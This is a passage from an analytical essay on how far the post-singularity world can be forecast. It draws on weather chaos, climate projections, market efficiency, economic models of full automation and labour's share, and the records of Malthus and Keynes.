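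Nobody could have issued these forecasts in advance, because the method requires knowing the outcome. The result shows that a starting state exists from which the model follows the real weather for a month, but nobody knows how to find that state when the forecast is made. Vonich and Hakim acknowledge this, and they depart from the usual definition of the predictability limit by defining it as the time beyond which no adjustment to the starting state helps.

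Some of the adjustments to the starting states probably compensated for GraphCast's own faults. When Vonich and Hakim fed the same adjusted states to Pangu-Weather, a machine-learned model with a different design, the error at four days fell by only 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. If the adjustments had only made the starting states more accurate, they should have helped both models by similar amounts.

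In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) also allowed small changes to GraphCast itself. Changing only the model improved the forecasts about as much as changing only the starting state, and so did many mixtures of the two. We therefore can't tell from the improvement how much of the original error came from bad measurements and how much from a bad model. They next accepted a change to the starting state only if it improved the forecasts of both models, and left the rest of the correction to GraphCast. This narrowed the gap between the two models' improvements from 64% to 10%. The smaller gap makes the corrected starting states more believable, but the method still uses the weather that actually occurred.

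The older estimates of two to three weeks remain the better guide to how far ahead forecasters can predict the weather in practice. The 30-day result weakens the case that tiny disturbances impose a hard limit at two weeks, although GraphCast works on a coarse grid and can't represent such disturbances at all. Historians of prediction face a similar problem. If they find facts, available in 1900, that pointed to the world of 2000, they have shown that a good starting point existed, but not that anyone in 1900 could have picked it out.

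### Why climate is easier than weather

When a weather forecast has lost all its skill, the forecaster can still use the long-run average for the place and season, and the usual spread around it. A resident of Chicago can be nearly certain in January that July will be warmer, though no model can predict the weather on 14 July. Small errors make the timing of each storm unpredictable, but the storms largely average out over a month, and the angle of the sun determines how much energy the city receives.

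The argument so far relies only on past records, but climate scientists also project averages for conditions that have not occurred since thermometer records began, such as twice the carbon dioxide of 1850. Lorenz's three equations illustrate how this is possible. Lecture notes from the ICTP, a physics institute in Trieste, describe how the behaviour changes with the heating *r*, from steady convection to a mixture of chaotic and periodic ranges. At *r* = 28 nobody can forecast *z* far ahead, but its average is about 23.5. If the heating drops to 10, the chaos stops and *z* settles at *r* − 1, which is 9.

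A forecaster with only the old record would keep predicting an average of 23.5 and be badly wrong, while one who knew the equations could work out the new value in a minute without any observations at the lower heating. The change was a structural break in the record, but the same equations held before and after it.

Climate projections also rely on stable laws, since the physics of radiation and air movement doesn't change when carbon dioxide rises. In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), Zeke Hausfather and colleagues compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007 with the warming that followed. Ten matched. Several of the others had assumed the wrong emissions, and 14 of the 17 matched once the researchers allowed for this. The physics was more reliable than the guesses about what people would do, so the projections were most successful as conditional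 forecasts of how much warming given emissions would cause.

In Branwen's example of zero to five degrees, the statistics are changing, but people can still forecast because they know what produces them. This makes it a better example than he suggested when he used it to illustrate a system with well-behaved statistics.

### Why good forecasts of share prices stop working

Markets are hard to predict partly because a share price moves when traders believe a forecast of it. Weather forecasts don't affect the weather in this way.

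The economist Paul Samuelson set out the argument in *Proof That Properly Anticipated Prices Fluctuate Randomly* (1965). Take a contract to deliver wheat in December, and suppose that competition pushes its price to the average December price that traders expect, given what they know:

*P*ₜ = E(*S* | *I*ₜ)

Here *S* is the price of wheat in December and *I*ₜ is the information traders have on day *t*. Tomorrow they will know more and will revise their estimate of the price. But they can't expect today to revise it upwards, because if they did, they would raise the estimate now. The average change they expect is therefore zero, whatever has happened to the price before.

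Suppose wheat will sell for 100 after a drought and 60 after good rain, and traders think the two equally likely, so the price is 80. One trader then buys a better weather model, which puts the chance of drought at 75% and makes a contract worth 90 on average. She buys contracts until the price is close to 90. Her forecast is sound, but the price now reflects it, so nobody else can profit from the same model. The price will still rise by about 10 or fall by about 30 when the weather becomes clear, but someone who knows everything the traders know has no reason to bet either way.

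In 1970 Eugene Fama, an economist at the University of Chicago, reviewed the evidence and called a market efficient if its prices fully reflect the available information. He saw that this is difficult to test because investors want a higher return for holding riskier shares. A pattern in returns may therefore be a mistake in the price or a fair reward for risk, and researchers can't tell which without a theory of what the reward should be.

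Markets also can't be perfectly efficient. Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz pointed out in 1980 that if prices contained all information, nobody would pay to collect any, so it could never get into prices. Some predictable profit has to remain, roughly enough to pay the people who look for it.

The best evidence that traders destroy patterns by using them comes from *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (2016), by David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff. They took 97 company characteristics that researchers had found to predict share returns, and measured the profits from trading on each one after the period its original study covered. Between the end of that period and publication, profits were 26% lower than in the original data, which suggests that some of the patterns were partly accidents of the sample. After publication, profits were 58% lower than in the original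 data. McLean and Pontiff attributed the further drop to investors who had read the research.

Professional investors do about as badly as the theory predicts. S&P Dow Jones Indices found that about nine in ten actively managed funds that buy shares in large American companies returned less than the S&P 500 over the 15 years to the end of 2024. Fees explain part of this, but managers who could forecast well would have earned enough to cover them.

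### What traders can still predict

Competition removes forecasts of direction because a trader can profit from them by buying or selling. It has much less effect on forecasts of how large the next move will be. The mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot noted in 1963 that large price changes tend to follow large changes, in either direction, and economists now model this with equations such as

σ²ₜ₊₁ = ω + α*r*²ₜ + βσ²ₜ,

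where *r* is the day's return and σ² is the variance that the model expects. With returns in per cent, take ω = 0.02, α = 0.08 and β = 0.90 (invented figures, but of a realistic size). On a quiet day the expected variance is 1, so a typical move is about 1%. After a sudden fall of 5%, it rises to 0.02 + 0.08 × 25 + 0.90 × 1 = 2.92, and a typical move the next day is 1.7%. The excess then shrinks by 2% a day and takes about 34 trading days to halve. So the model gives a useful forecast of turbulence for weeks ahead without any opinion about whether prices will go up or down.

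Market returns also have persistent fat tails, meaning that extreme moves happen more often than a bell curve predicts. If daily returns followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1%, a fall of 5% or more would happen about once in 14,000 years. The S&P 500 fell by more than 5% on four days in March 2020 alone. That month also shows how large moves cluster, since a 5% fall is not very surprising once typical daily moves have reached 4%.

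The last of Branwen's stable features is the long-run return. Elroy Dimson, Paul Marsh and Mike Staunton, who compile a yearbook of market history, put the return on American shares from 1900 to 2024 at about 6.6% a year after inflation. Noise obscures this return over short periods. Suppose a share index rises by 0.03% on an average day, with a standard deviation of 1%. The average gain grows in proportion to the number of days, but the noise grows only with its square root, so the chance that the index is higher at the end is about 51% after a day, 68% after a year and 99% after 25 years. As with Bostrom's traveller, it is easier to forecast further ahead, in this case whether the index will have risen.

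The 99% figure depends on the assumption that nothing about the market changes for 25 years. Japan's Nikkei index reached a peak in December 1989 and didn't pass it until February 2024. Annual American returns have a standard deviation of about 20%, so even 125 years of data fix the average only to within about 3.5 percentage points either way. The United States is also the market that did well, whereas investors who held Russian shares in 1917 or Chinese shares in 1949 lost everything when revolutionary governments took over the companies. Before 1914, a Russian economist could have carefully calculated the average return, the clustering and the thickness of the tails, but those calculations wouldn't have helped predict the loss.

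### Three different ways to be wrong

Forecasts of storms, share prices and Russian investments failed for separate reasons, which call for separate remedies:

| What defeats the forecast | Example | What would improve it | What people can still predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of small errors | A storm three weeks away | Better measurements, with limited gains | Seasonal averages and their spread |
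| Traders acting on forecasts | Next month's share prices | Knowledge that other traders lack | The likely size of moves, and roughly the long-run return |
| A structural break | Russian shares after 1917 | Knowing what produced the old pattern | Whatever the break leaves intact |

The sources of unpredictability in weather and markets could all affect forecasts of the world after the transition. Small errors would matter most if a few close decisions determined which group built the first superintelligence and what values it had. But the atmosphere passes through similar conditions every year, so meteorologists can fall back on known averages and check whether it rains on about 30% of the days to which they gave a 30% chance. The transition would happen only once, so forecasters would have no record of earlier transitions to consult. If early accidents led to lock-in, their effects wouldn't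 average out as the effects of storms do.

Samuelson's argument may carry over well, because it applies to traders who compete for profit and revise their estimates sensibly, whether or not they are human. If many powers existed after the transition and still traded assets, people would probably find price changes even harder to predict than they do now, because the traders would act sooner on anything a human could notice. This is a forecast about the later world, although it is a forecast that people won't be able to predict price changes. The argument fails under a singleton, which would have nobody to trade with.

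Vinge's claim that we must discard our old models is about a structural break. Szabo's examples of literacy and the sexual revolution are also structural breaks, so they support his position much better than weather and share prices do. If people have lived through several changes to which nobody had assigned a probability, another such change would not be new in kind. We would need to check the historical record to see how far people failed to foresee those changes. But even if Szabo is right, he has answered only the claim that the unpredictability is new. A person in the 1440s could not have predicted anything about printing from the fact that every age has surprises.

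Branwen's reply has the opposite weakness. He was right that weather and markets have stable statistics and that nobody has any for the world after the transition. But it doesn't follow, as he concluded, that people can do no better than a maximum-entropy guess unless they intervene. When climate scientists made their forecasts in the 1970s, they had no statistics for a world with today's carbon dioxide levels, but they had a theory of what produces the averages and reasons to think it would still hold. They could also test the physics of radiation in a laboratory. Nobody has a comparably tested theory of politics among machines, so Branwen's pessimism is more reasonable about institutions than about energy or prices.

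### Which regularities could outlast the transition

Whether a pattern will survive a break depends on its cause, and some causes are much better understood than others. In the same post, Szabo relied on one of the safest patterns. He argued that the number of particles within reach limits how much information anyone can process, and that this number can grow at most with the cube of time, because the reachable region is at most a sphere whose surface expands at the speed of light. Under cubic growth, each doubling takes 26% of the time that has already passed, so doublings take longer and longer and growth is no longer exponential. A civilisation that had been expanding for 1,000 years would need another 260 to double its resources.

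Branwen answered that the physical limits on computing are so high that they might as well be infinite, citing estimates by the physicist Seth Lloyd. This can be true even if the cubic limit holds, because that limit rules out an economy that doubles every month forever but doesn't restrict growth in the first few years, when there would still be a great deal of unused matter nearby.

The regularities of financial markets are much less secure. Economists can describe precisely how large price moves cluster, but they don't agree on why. The clustering may come from the way news arrives, or from traders who borrow heavily and have to sell together when prices fall. Without knowing which, nobody can say whether markets full of machines would show the same pattern. Economists have better theories of long-run returns on investment. The usual explanation is that people demand a return because they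 would rather consume now than later and because they dislike risk. Owners who didn't age, or who kept copies of themselves in several places, might accept much lower returns. But growth might raise returns, so even the direction of the change is unclear.

Later in the comments, Szabo forecast that a vast number of highly specialised programs would take over nearly all intellectual work. Humans would live on income from shares in the companies that owned the programs, or earn money from other humans by playing sports and running nail salons. He thought that no general intelligence would ever compete with the specialised programs, and he saw no single moment at which humans would become obsolete. He acknowledged that his forecast assumed ownership would still work and people would keep control of their machines, which he considered a problem of computer security. He hoped that programmers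 could make machines as hard to break into as the best codes are to crack. If they can't, his human shareholders would be relying on property rights to last, as Russian investors were before 1917.

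## Whether economic models survive when machines replace labour

Economists already model the present economy with production functions, equations that relate an economy's output to its inputs. They can use the same equations to describe a world like Szabo's, where machines do nearly all intellectual work, by changing the numbers as machines improve. It is harder to know whether "labour", "capital" and "consumer" would still refer to the same things in that world.

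### One equation for three ages

Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, sums up economic history in three production functions. In farming societies, output was

*Y* = *A F*(*T*, *L*),

where *T* is land, *L* is labour and *A* is the level of technology. Nobody could make more land, so population grew until wages fell to subsistence. In industrial societies capital, *K*, meaning machines, buildings and other equipment, takes the place of land. People can accumulate capital much faster than they can raise workers. That made labour the scarce input, and in advanced countries output and wages both rose about 20-fold. For a world with AGI, Korinek writes

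*Y* = *A F*(*K*, *L* + *M*),

where *M* stands for computers and robots that can do any work a person can.

Adding workers and machines together in the production function treats them as interchangeable. A shortage of workers then no longer limits output, because companies can build more machines, and labour loses the scarcity that made it valuable. Korinek bases this on the assumption that AGI can do all cognitive work and that robots can soon afterwards do all physical work. Economists can't test this assumption with data from the industrial age, because no such machines existed then.

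### What a millionfold rise in capital does

Most models let machines replace workers only to some degree, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to capital, firms use about σ% more capital per worker. At zero, the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. With equal weights on capital and labour, the usual equation is

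*Y* = (½*K*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

This is the CES form that Hanson used to join one growth mode to the next. When σ is 1, it becomes the square root of *K* × *L*.

In one example, an economy starts with one unit each of labour and capital. Output is 1, and each input earns half of it. Capital then grows a millionfold while labour stays fixed. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between them, is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and output rises to 1/(½ ÷ 1,000,000 + ½), or just under 2. If σ is 2, then ρ is ½ and output rises to (500 + ½)², or about 250,000.

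| | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 2-fold rise | 1,000-fold rise | 250,000-fold rise |
| Labour's share of income | nearly all | half | about a thousandth |
| Wage | 4-fold rise | 1,000-fold rise | 500-fold rise |
| Return on a unit of capital | falls almost to zero | falls to a thousandth | falls by half |

At an elasticity of 2, workers get a thousandth of all income and still earn 500 times their old wage. Labour's share can therefore collapse without workers becoming poor. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) finds that as AI multiplies, labour's share falls if the elasticity between AI and workers is above 1, but the wage falls only if it is above about 3. The wage can fall in that model because AI and workers also need ordinary physical capital, which is spread more thinly as AI multiplies. The example in the table has no third input, so its wage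 can't fall at any elasticity.

The elasticity also determines whether an economy can keep growing just by accumulating capital. At an elasticity of 2, the return on capital never falls below half its starting value, however much capital there is. If that is enough to cover wear and tear, the economy can grow forever as owners reinvest their profits. At an elasticity of 1 or below, the return falls towards zero, and growth stops unless technology improves.

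Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, cite a review of 2,419 estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, drawn from 77 studies. The review found robust evidence, at least for the United States, that capital is not highly substitutable for labour. But all these estimates come from economies where people were still necessary. If capital only doubles, output rises 1.33-fold at an elasticity of 0.5 and 1.46-fold at 2, a difference of less than 10%. Labour's share differs more, at 67% in the first case and 41% in the second, so it is a better test. Economists can therefore estimate the elasticity within today's range, but no measurement shows that the same value applies a million times further out. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) warns that the elasticity may not be a stable feature of an economy at all.

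### If compute can do every kind of work

An elasticity measured today partly reflects which tasks machines can't yet do. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models the tasks themselves. Pascual Restrepo is a Yale economist who also sits on an advisory council of the AI company Anthropic. In his model, the amount of any kind of work that gets done is

*X* = *L* + *Q*/α,

where *L* is the human labour spent on it, *Q* is the compute spent on it, and α is the compute needed to replace one unit of human work. AGI means that α is finite for every kind of work, including work that requires robots. Restrepo also assumes that total compute grows without limit.

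He calls work a bottleneck if output can't keep growing unless that work expands too or becomes infinitely valuable. His examples include producing energy and feeding people. Other work is supplementary, which might include hospitality, crafts and perhaps academic economics. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose machines do some of the bottleneck work and people do the rest.
2. The machines' part keeps expanding, while the people's part stays fixed and becomes ever more valuable.
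3. At some point it pays to spend compute on the people's part as well, however large α is.
4. Compute therefore ends up doing some of every kind of bottleneck work, and an hour of human labour is worth only the compute it saves.

If replacing an hour of a surveyor's work takes 50 units of compute, and each unit produces $2 of output, the surveyor earns $100 an hour (the figures are invented). The wage stays at $100 even if total output grows a millionfold. Hanson's argument that copying drives wages down relies on a similar cap on wages. Supplementary work can stay entirely human, but it pays less than the value of the compute needed to replace it, because otherwise companies would automate it.

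Restrepo shows that in the long run output grows in proportion to compute and labour's share of income tends to zero, however poorly one task substitutes for another. An economy that behaves like the σ = 0.5 column today could therefore eventually behave as if machines and workers were perfect substitutes.

The limit could be far off. Restrepo puts the world's present computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations per second and a human brain's at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. If replacing a worker takes as much computing as a brain does, eight billion people are equivalent to 8 × 10²⁵ to 8 × 10²⁷ operations per second. For labour's share to fall to 1%, compute would have to grow to roughly a hundred times that, or between 8 million and 800 million times the present level. More efficient programs would reduce the growth required.

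In Restrepo's model, total wages also never fall below their level before AGI. If they did, a group of workers could move to a zone without AGI, produce what they used to produce, and be better off. This argument requires compute and human skill to be the only scarce inputs. Otherwise, people in the zone would have to outbid machine owners for land and energy, and Epoch AI expects that competition to push wages below subsistence. Restrepo acknowledges this exception but expects AGI to expand the supply of land and energy.

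How wages reach their final level depends on which input is scarce. If compute is scarce, companies automate tasks gradually and each worker's wage changes smoothly. If compute is plentiful but programs are scarce, companies automate a task as soon as somebody works out how, and wages can jump up or down. When the last task that uses a skill becomes automatable, the wage for that skill drops immediately. So even within one model, people could know where wages will end up without knowing who will lose income next year.

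### Research that speeds up research

Machines that can do all work can also do research. Restrepo represents this by letting technology, *Z*, grow at the rate

*Z*^(−β) × (research done),

where a larger β means that discoveries get harder to make more quickly as technology advances. If compute grows at a rate *g*, output then grows at *g* × (1 + 1/β). With compute growing at 20% a year and β equal to 2, output grows at 30%. That is extraordinary by historical standards but steady, and Restrepo concludes that AGI doesn't necessarily lead to a growth explosion.

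However, Restrepo takes the growth of compute as given, whereas companies pay for compute out of what the economy produces. Suppose they spend a fixed share of output on it, and nothing else is scarce. Better technology then makes compute grow faster, more compute speeds up research, and research improves technology again, so growth accelerates whatever the value of β. Trammell and Patel similarly expect acceleration because better technology would let machines build machines faster. The steady growth in Restrepo's model comes from an assumption about the supply of compute, so it is not good evidence against an explosion.

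Even full automation of research may not make progress accelerate if compute stops growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes ordinary feedback loops, which most technologies have, from a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI systems speed up their own progress without any growth in human labour or training compute. In a simple case, an AI twice as good does research twice as fast. If each doubling of quality needs 1.5 times as much research as the one before, successive doublings take 12, 9 and 6.75 months. If each needs three times as much, they take 12, 18 and 27 months, so progress slows down even though no human is involved. Economists could now measure how quickly discoveries get harder, but the measurement would have the same weakness as the elasticity, because it would come from the present range.

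### Small estimates and weak links

In 2024 the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu circulated a much smaller estimate. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) uses Hulten's theorem to calculate the productivity gain by multiplying the share of tasks that AI affects by the average saving on each. In Fortune (2024) he put the share at 4.6% of tasks in the American economy within a decade, and the average gain at about 14%. That makes productivity about 0.66% higher after ten years, which equals about four months of growth at the normal American rate of about 2% a year. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* gives his estimate of the corresponding GDP gain as 1.1 to 1.6% over the decade.

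Acemoglu's estimate doesn't contradict Restrepo's, because it is a forecast for one decade that assumes AI tools stay modest. Acemoglu took his inputs from the tools of the time, and Hulten's theorem is an approximation that works best for small changes. Someone who believes that machines will eventually do everything can accept his arithmetic and reject only the 4.6%. The estimate therefore gives no reason to expect modest effects after an intelligence explosion.

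A stronger reason to expect slow growth is that production, like a chain, is limited by its weakest links. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that growth will not accelerate until machines do the vast majority of the tasks that hold production back. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, and machines do a share *s* of all work, by value, infinitely well while everyone else works as before, output can rise only to 1/(1 − *s*) times its old level. Software is about 2% of American GDP, so unlimited free software would raise output by about 2%. Automating half of all work would double output, automating 90% would multiply it by ten, and automating 99% by a hundred. The gains would be larger if displaced workers moved into the remaining jobs, but most would still come only as the last tasks were automated.

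*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) applies a model of this kind to American data. It finds that, within a given task, the productivity of capital has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than that of labour, so each task starts to improve faster once machines take it over. Automation accounts for about half of past growth, according to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk by Jones and Tonetti. Their simulations of the future, as reported in Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), show output about 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion that people might detect some time after 2100.

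The same model can yield very different growth figures. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, notes that growth reaches 13% a year by 2040 in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, which extends something like Moore's law to every task. The blog's author, Peter McCluskey, expects at least 30% by then because he thinks automation will come sooner. The disagreement is mostly about what machines will be able to do and when, which economic theory can't settle. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* openly assumes a schedule for automation, the largest source of uncertainty, and works out the consequences.

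### Who owns the machines and who buys the output

Trammell, an economist, and Patel, a podcast host, ask who would receive the income if machines did everything. They argue that inequality from accumulating capital corrected itself in the past. Extra hammers are of little use without extra hands, so as the rich accumulated capital, its return fell and wages rose. Capital's share of income in developed countries has stayed between 20 and 40%. They argue that once machines can work without people, accumulating capital will no longer raise wages enough to keep up with income from capital, and capital's share will rise towards 100%.

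Differences in saving would then compound without limit. Suppose capital earns 30% a year and two people start equally rich. One reinvests all their income and the other spends half. After 20 years the first is about 12 times as rich as the second, and after 40 years about 135 times. Trammell and Patel add that rich investors often earn higher returns, partly because they can buy into private companies. They conclude that, unless governments redistribute capital, nearly everything will eventually belong to those who were richest at the transition and saved the most, or to their heirs. Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up, combining imported equipment with underused labour.

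In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) separates the claim that labour's share of income will go to zero from the claim that a global tax on capital is then essentially the only remedy. The second claim requires many more assumptions, including some about how easily owners can move capital abroad. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi lists other premises of the essay, including an unstated one that the universe will continue to support humanity.

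Even the claim about labour's share depends on what people want. Three months later, Trammell set out the opposing case in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). Suppose a person's satisfaction is

10(1 − *e*^(−*K*)) + (1 − *e*^(−*L*)),

where *K* is the amount of machine-made goods and *L* the amount of goods that only humans can provide, such as live concerts. Machine-made goods can offer ten times as much satisfaction in total. But with *L* fixed at 1, labour's share of spending is 9% when *K* is 1, 52% when *K* is 5 and 99% when *K* is 10. By then people have so many machine-made goods that another one adds almost nothing. A mild taste for human performers is enough to reverse the forecast, and standard models miss this because they lump all goods together as "output".

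Trammell still expects labour's share to fall, because new inventions can keep drawing spending away from human performers. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have argued that people would tire of more horses and cheese and one day spend nearly all their income on singers, but inventors kept producing new things to want. Machines could invent many more, and could make everything else so enjoyable that few people would give up an evening for a human concert. This seems plausible, but it depends on future tastes and inventions, which are much harder to forecast than computing costs.

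If people don't invent enough new things, the economy might shrink. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas describes an island where machines catch all the fish and pick all the coconuts. The workers have no wages and the owners already have all the food they want, so the machines stand idle. In a numerical version, labour's share falls from 60% to 5% and output falls by almost half. Imas thinks the conditions are too extreme to hold in practice, since owners would find new things to buy or invest in and governments would respond. Output also falls only if humans are the only buyers.

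### When a measured relation fails

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas explained why a measured economic relation can fail when a government tries to use it. In the 1960s, low unemployment tended to accompany high inflation, and some economists inferred that governments could create more jobs by accepting higher inflation. But workers and firms learned to expect the inflation and built it into wages and prices. In the 1970s inflation and unemployment were both high. The earlier relation was real, but it depended on expectations that the policy changed.

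Lucas concluded that economists should build models from things that policy changes don't affect, chiefly people's tastes and the available technology. This works reasonably well for a tax reform. It works less well for predicting the effects of an intelligence explosion, which by definition changes technology and might also change whose tastes matter.

The elasticity of substitution illustrates the problem clearly, because in Restrepo's model its measured value stops being a useful guide once compute can do all the work. His task model is less vulnerable because it explains why the relation held and what would replace it, much as Lorenz's equations still gave the right average after the heating changed. But Lorenz's equations covered everything in his imaginary fluid, whereas Restrepo also has to assume competitive markets, in which each worker and each owner of compute is paid what they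 add to output.

### Kulveit's objection and the replies

Jan Kulveit, who studies AI alignment at Charles University in Prague, made a broader objection in February 2026. He argued that the hard part of economics is choosing a few quantities to represent a very complicated world, and that solving the equations afterwards is fairly trivial. Economists learned to make that choice in human economies. He called most economic modelling of the world after AGI "irrelevant or actively misleading", and thought it left people more confused than if they had admitted they didn't know.

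One of his examples is the consumer. Economists ultimately value output by what humans want and treat profit as a means to human consumption. If AI systems owned capital and spent money on goals of their own, that spending should probably count as consumption too.

He also doubts that human preferences would stay fixed. Parents can often change what a five-year-old wants just by pointing out consequences or showing her something new, and far more capable machines might be able to do the same to adults. A forecast based on what people want would then leave out what determines those wants.

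His third example is property rights. Ownership is often just a row in a database that a state or company maintains, and it matters only while somebody with enough power enforces it. An economist who assumes that property is secure is therefore assuming a lot about politics and force.

Kulveit also criticised the use of comparative advantage, the principle that two parties gain from trade even if one is better at everything. The principle holds because the better producer has to give up one job to do another. A company that can start another copy of an AI gives up only the cost of running the copy. Trade could still benefit both sides, but human labour might sell for a ten-thousandth of the minimum wage.

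He illustrated the overall danger with an analysis that takes the usual view on ten considerations, each of which could reverse its result. If the usual view has a 60% chance of being right each time, the analysis holds in only 0.6% of cases. This assumes that the ten are independent and that the conclusion depends on all of them. A conclusion that depends on only two would hold in 36% of cases.

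A commenter who sympathised with Kulveit's general point was disappointed that he hadn't shown a model whose conclusion fails. The commenter asked which results would change if some AI systems were consumers or could influence human preferences, and thought that forecasts of explosive growth or a shrinking labour share would stay the same. Kulveit replied that he hadn't wanted to dissect individual papers but had named two in a footnote, Acemoglu's estimate and Trammell and Patel's essay. He wrote that the central assumptions in both are implicit and unlikely to hold, and put the chance that they hold at about one in a thousand for Acemoglu and one in a hundred for Trammell and Patel. He named Korinek as the main example of an economist who avoids these mistakes.

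Kulveit's answer doesn't meet the objection, because an essay can rest on unlikely premises and still reach a conclusion that would hold without them. If AI systems owned themselves and kept their earnings, for instance, labour's share would fall at least as far as Trammell and Patel expect. The commenter was right about those two forecasts, but the conclusions of other models do depend on their premises. Imas's island would not lack customers if the machines wanted things too, and in Trammell's concert example, labour's share stays high only if the concert-goers are the ones spending and their tastes last.

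Another commenter pointed out that most models assume nearly perfect competition, although AI may concentrate market power, especially among hardware makers. An economist who commented largely agreed with Kulveit and explained that journals prefer small changes to established models, which makes unfamiliar ones very hard to publish. So even if many published models share an assumption, that is weak evidence that it would still hold after the transition.

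### Which conclusions need which assumptions

Sorting the forecasts by their dependence on human consumers, stable preferences and enforced property rights gives a rough order of reliability:

| Forecast | Disputed assumptions it needs | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Physical output can grow about as fast as compute | None | Machines can do all bottleneck work, and land and energy don't run short |
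| Labour's share of income tends to zero | Preferences, in part: no lasting taste for human-made goods strong enough to offset abundance | The same |
| Total wages don't fall below today's | Property rights, so that workers keep their pay and can trade | Competition, and no scarce inputs except compute and skill |
| Output shrinks for lack of buyers | All three | Owners neither invest their savings nor find new things to want |
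| The heirs of the most patient savers own nearly everything | All three | No large redistribution |

Enforced property rights matter in three of the table's five rows, so a theory of who would enforce them may help a forecaster more than a better estimate of the elasticity. The table also shows that forecasting the size of the economy takes fewer doubtful assumptions than forecasting how humans would fare in it. If each of the three assumptions independently has a 70% chance of being true, the forecast about heirs has at most a 34% chance, and less after allowing for redistribution. Doubts about these assumptions do not change the forecast about physical output.

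That forecast still describes only how output could grow. Fast growth doesn't require human customers, but it requires some agent to keep building machines. If a singleton (a single agent in control of the world) chose to stop, even the best-supported growth model would be wrong.

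## How well past great changes were forecast

Economists can't yet test their models of a fully automated world, but we can look for forecasts of the two earlier speed-ups in Hanson's growth record, the spread of farming and the Industrial Revolution. Nobody left a written forecast before farming began. Bostrom cites the economist Robert Heilbroner, who argued that until about the start of the eighteenth century almost everyone expected material life to stay the same. We can therefore check forecasts only from the Industrial Revolution, and the best-known one was wrong.

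### What Malthus got wrong

Thomas Malthus, an English clergyman, published *An Essay on the Principle of Population* in 1798. He argued that an unchecked population can double every 25 years, while food production can at best rise by the same fixed amount in each 25-year period. If Britain started with 7 million people and just enough food for them, a century of unchecked growth would leave it with 112 million people and food for 35 million. Malthus forecast that hunger, disease, delayed marriage and vice would prevent such growth and keep the population down to what the land could feed, so most people could never be much better off for long.

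A modern version of his model writes income per person as

*y* = *A*(*T*/*L*)^β,

where *A* is technology, *T* is land, *L* is population and β is land's share of income. Since the amount of land is fixed, income per person grows at the rate *g* − β*n*, where *g* is the growth rate of technology and *n* that of population. When incomes rise, more children survive and *n* goes up, until β*n* equals *g* and incomes stop rising. If land's share is a third and technology improves by 0.1% a year, population growth of only 0.3% a year uses up the whole gain.

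Malthus's theory fits the centuries before him quite well. The Black Death and later plagues cut England's population by about half, and real wages roughly doubled over the following century. They fell again as the population recovered.

Then two of his assumptions failed. First, technology began to improve too fast for population growth to cancel the gains. In the model, even a population that doubles every 25 years, or grows by 2.8% a year, can't cancel them if technology improves by more than about 0.9% a year. Between 1801 and 1901 Britain's population grew by about 1.3% a year and income per person by about 0.8%, which implies that technology improved by about 1.2% a year. That estimate counts investment in machinery and cheap foreign grain as technology, and by 1914 Britain imported about four-fifths of its wheat. The second assumption failed later, when people became richer but chose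 to have fewer children. The average fell from about five per woman in the 1870s to about two in the 1930s.

Malthus's rule allowed the food supply to grow fivefold in a century. Britain's population grew only about three and a half times, from 10.5 million to 37 million, so the error in his forecast was not his limit on food.

The French mathematician Condorcet, whom Malthus was writing to refute, had made a better forecast. In a book published in 1795, he predicted that science would raise crop yields and that people would choose to limit births. But Adam Smith, like Malthus, had thought that a country's growth would eventually reach a limit, and David Ricardo later agreed. It is hard to see what evidence could have justified a reader in 1798 in preferring Condorcet's optimism to a model that explained the past.

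We also learn little from a single failure about how often such forecasts fail. If forecasters as good as Malthus were right three times in four, there would still be a one-in-four chance of seeing a failure in our only trial. His failure is also weak evidence against Hanson's forecast that copying workers would drive wages down. Parents stopped responding to higher incomes by having more children, but a company that profits from each extra copy of a worker has no such reason to stop making copies.

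### Keynes on income and working hours

In his 1930 essay *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, John Maynard Keynes predicted that in a hundred years living standards in advanced countries would be four to eight times as high, and that people would work about 15 hours a week.

His range for income implies growth of 1.4 to 2.1% a year. Income per person has since risen six- or sevenfold in the United States and between four- and fivefold in Britain, so he was right with a few years to spare, even though he had assumed no important wars or increase in population. He was badly wrong about hours. In 2023 the average American worker worked about 1,800 hours, or 35 a week, and the average German about 1,340, or 26 a week.

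Keynes forecast incomes by extending the growth that industrial countries already had. To forecast working hours, he needed a theory of what people would want once they were rich. He distinguished needs that people feel regardless of what others have from the desire to be better off than others. He admitted that this desire might be insatiable, but he expected the first kind of need to be satisfied soon enough for people to prefer leisure. At present productivity, Americans could work 15 hours a week and still produce nearly three times as much per person as in 1930, but they have mostly chosen more goods over more leisure.

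The essay gives another reason to trust forecasts of total output more than forecasts of how people will live. But like Hanson's test from 1900, it covers only changes within the industrial age, so it is much weaker evidence about a technological singularity.

### Forecasts up to 25 years ahead

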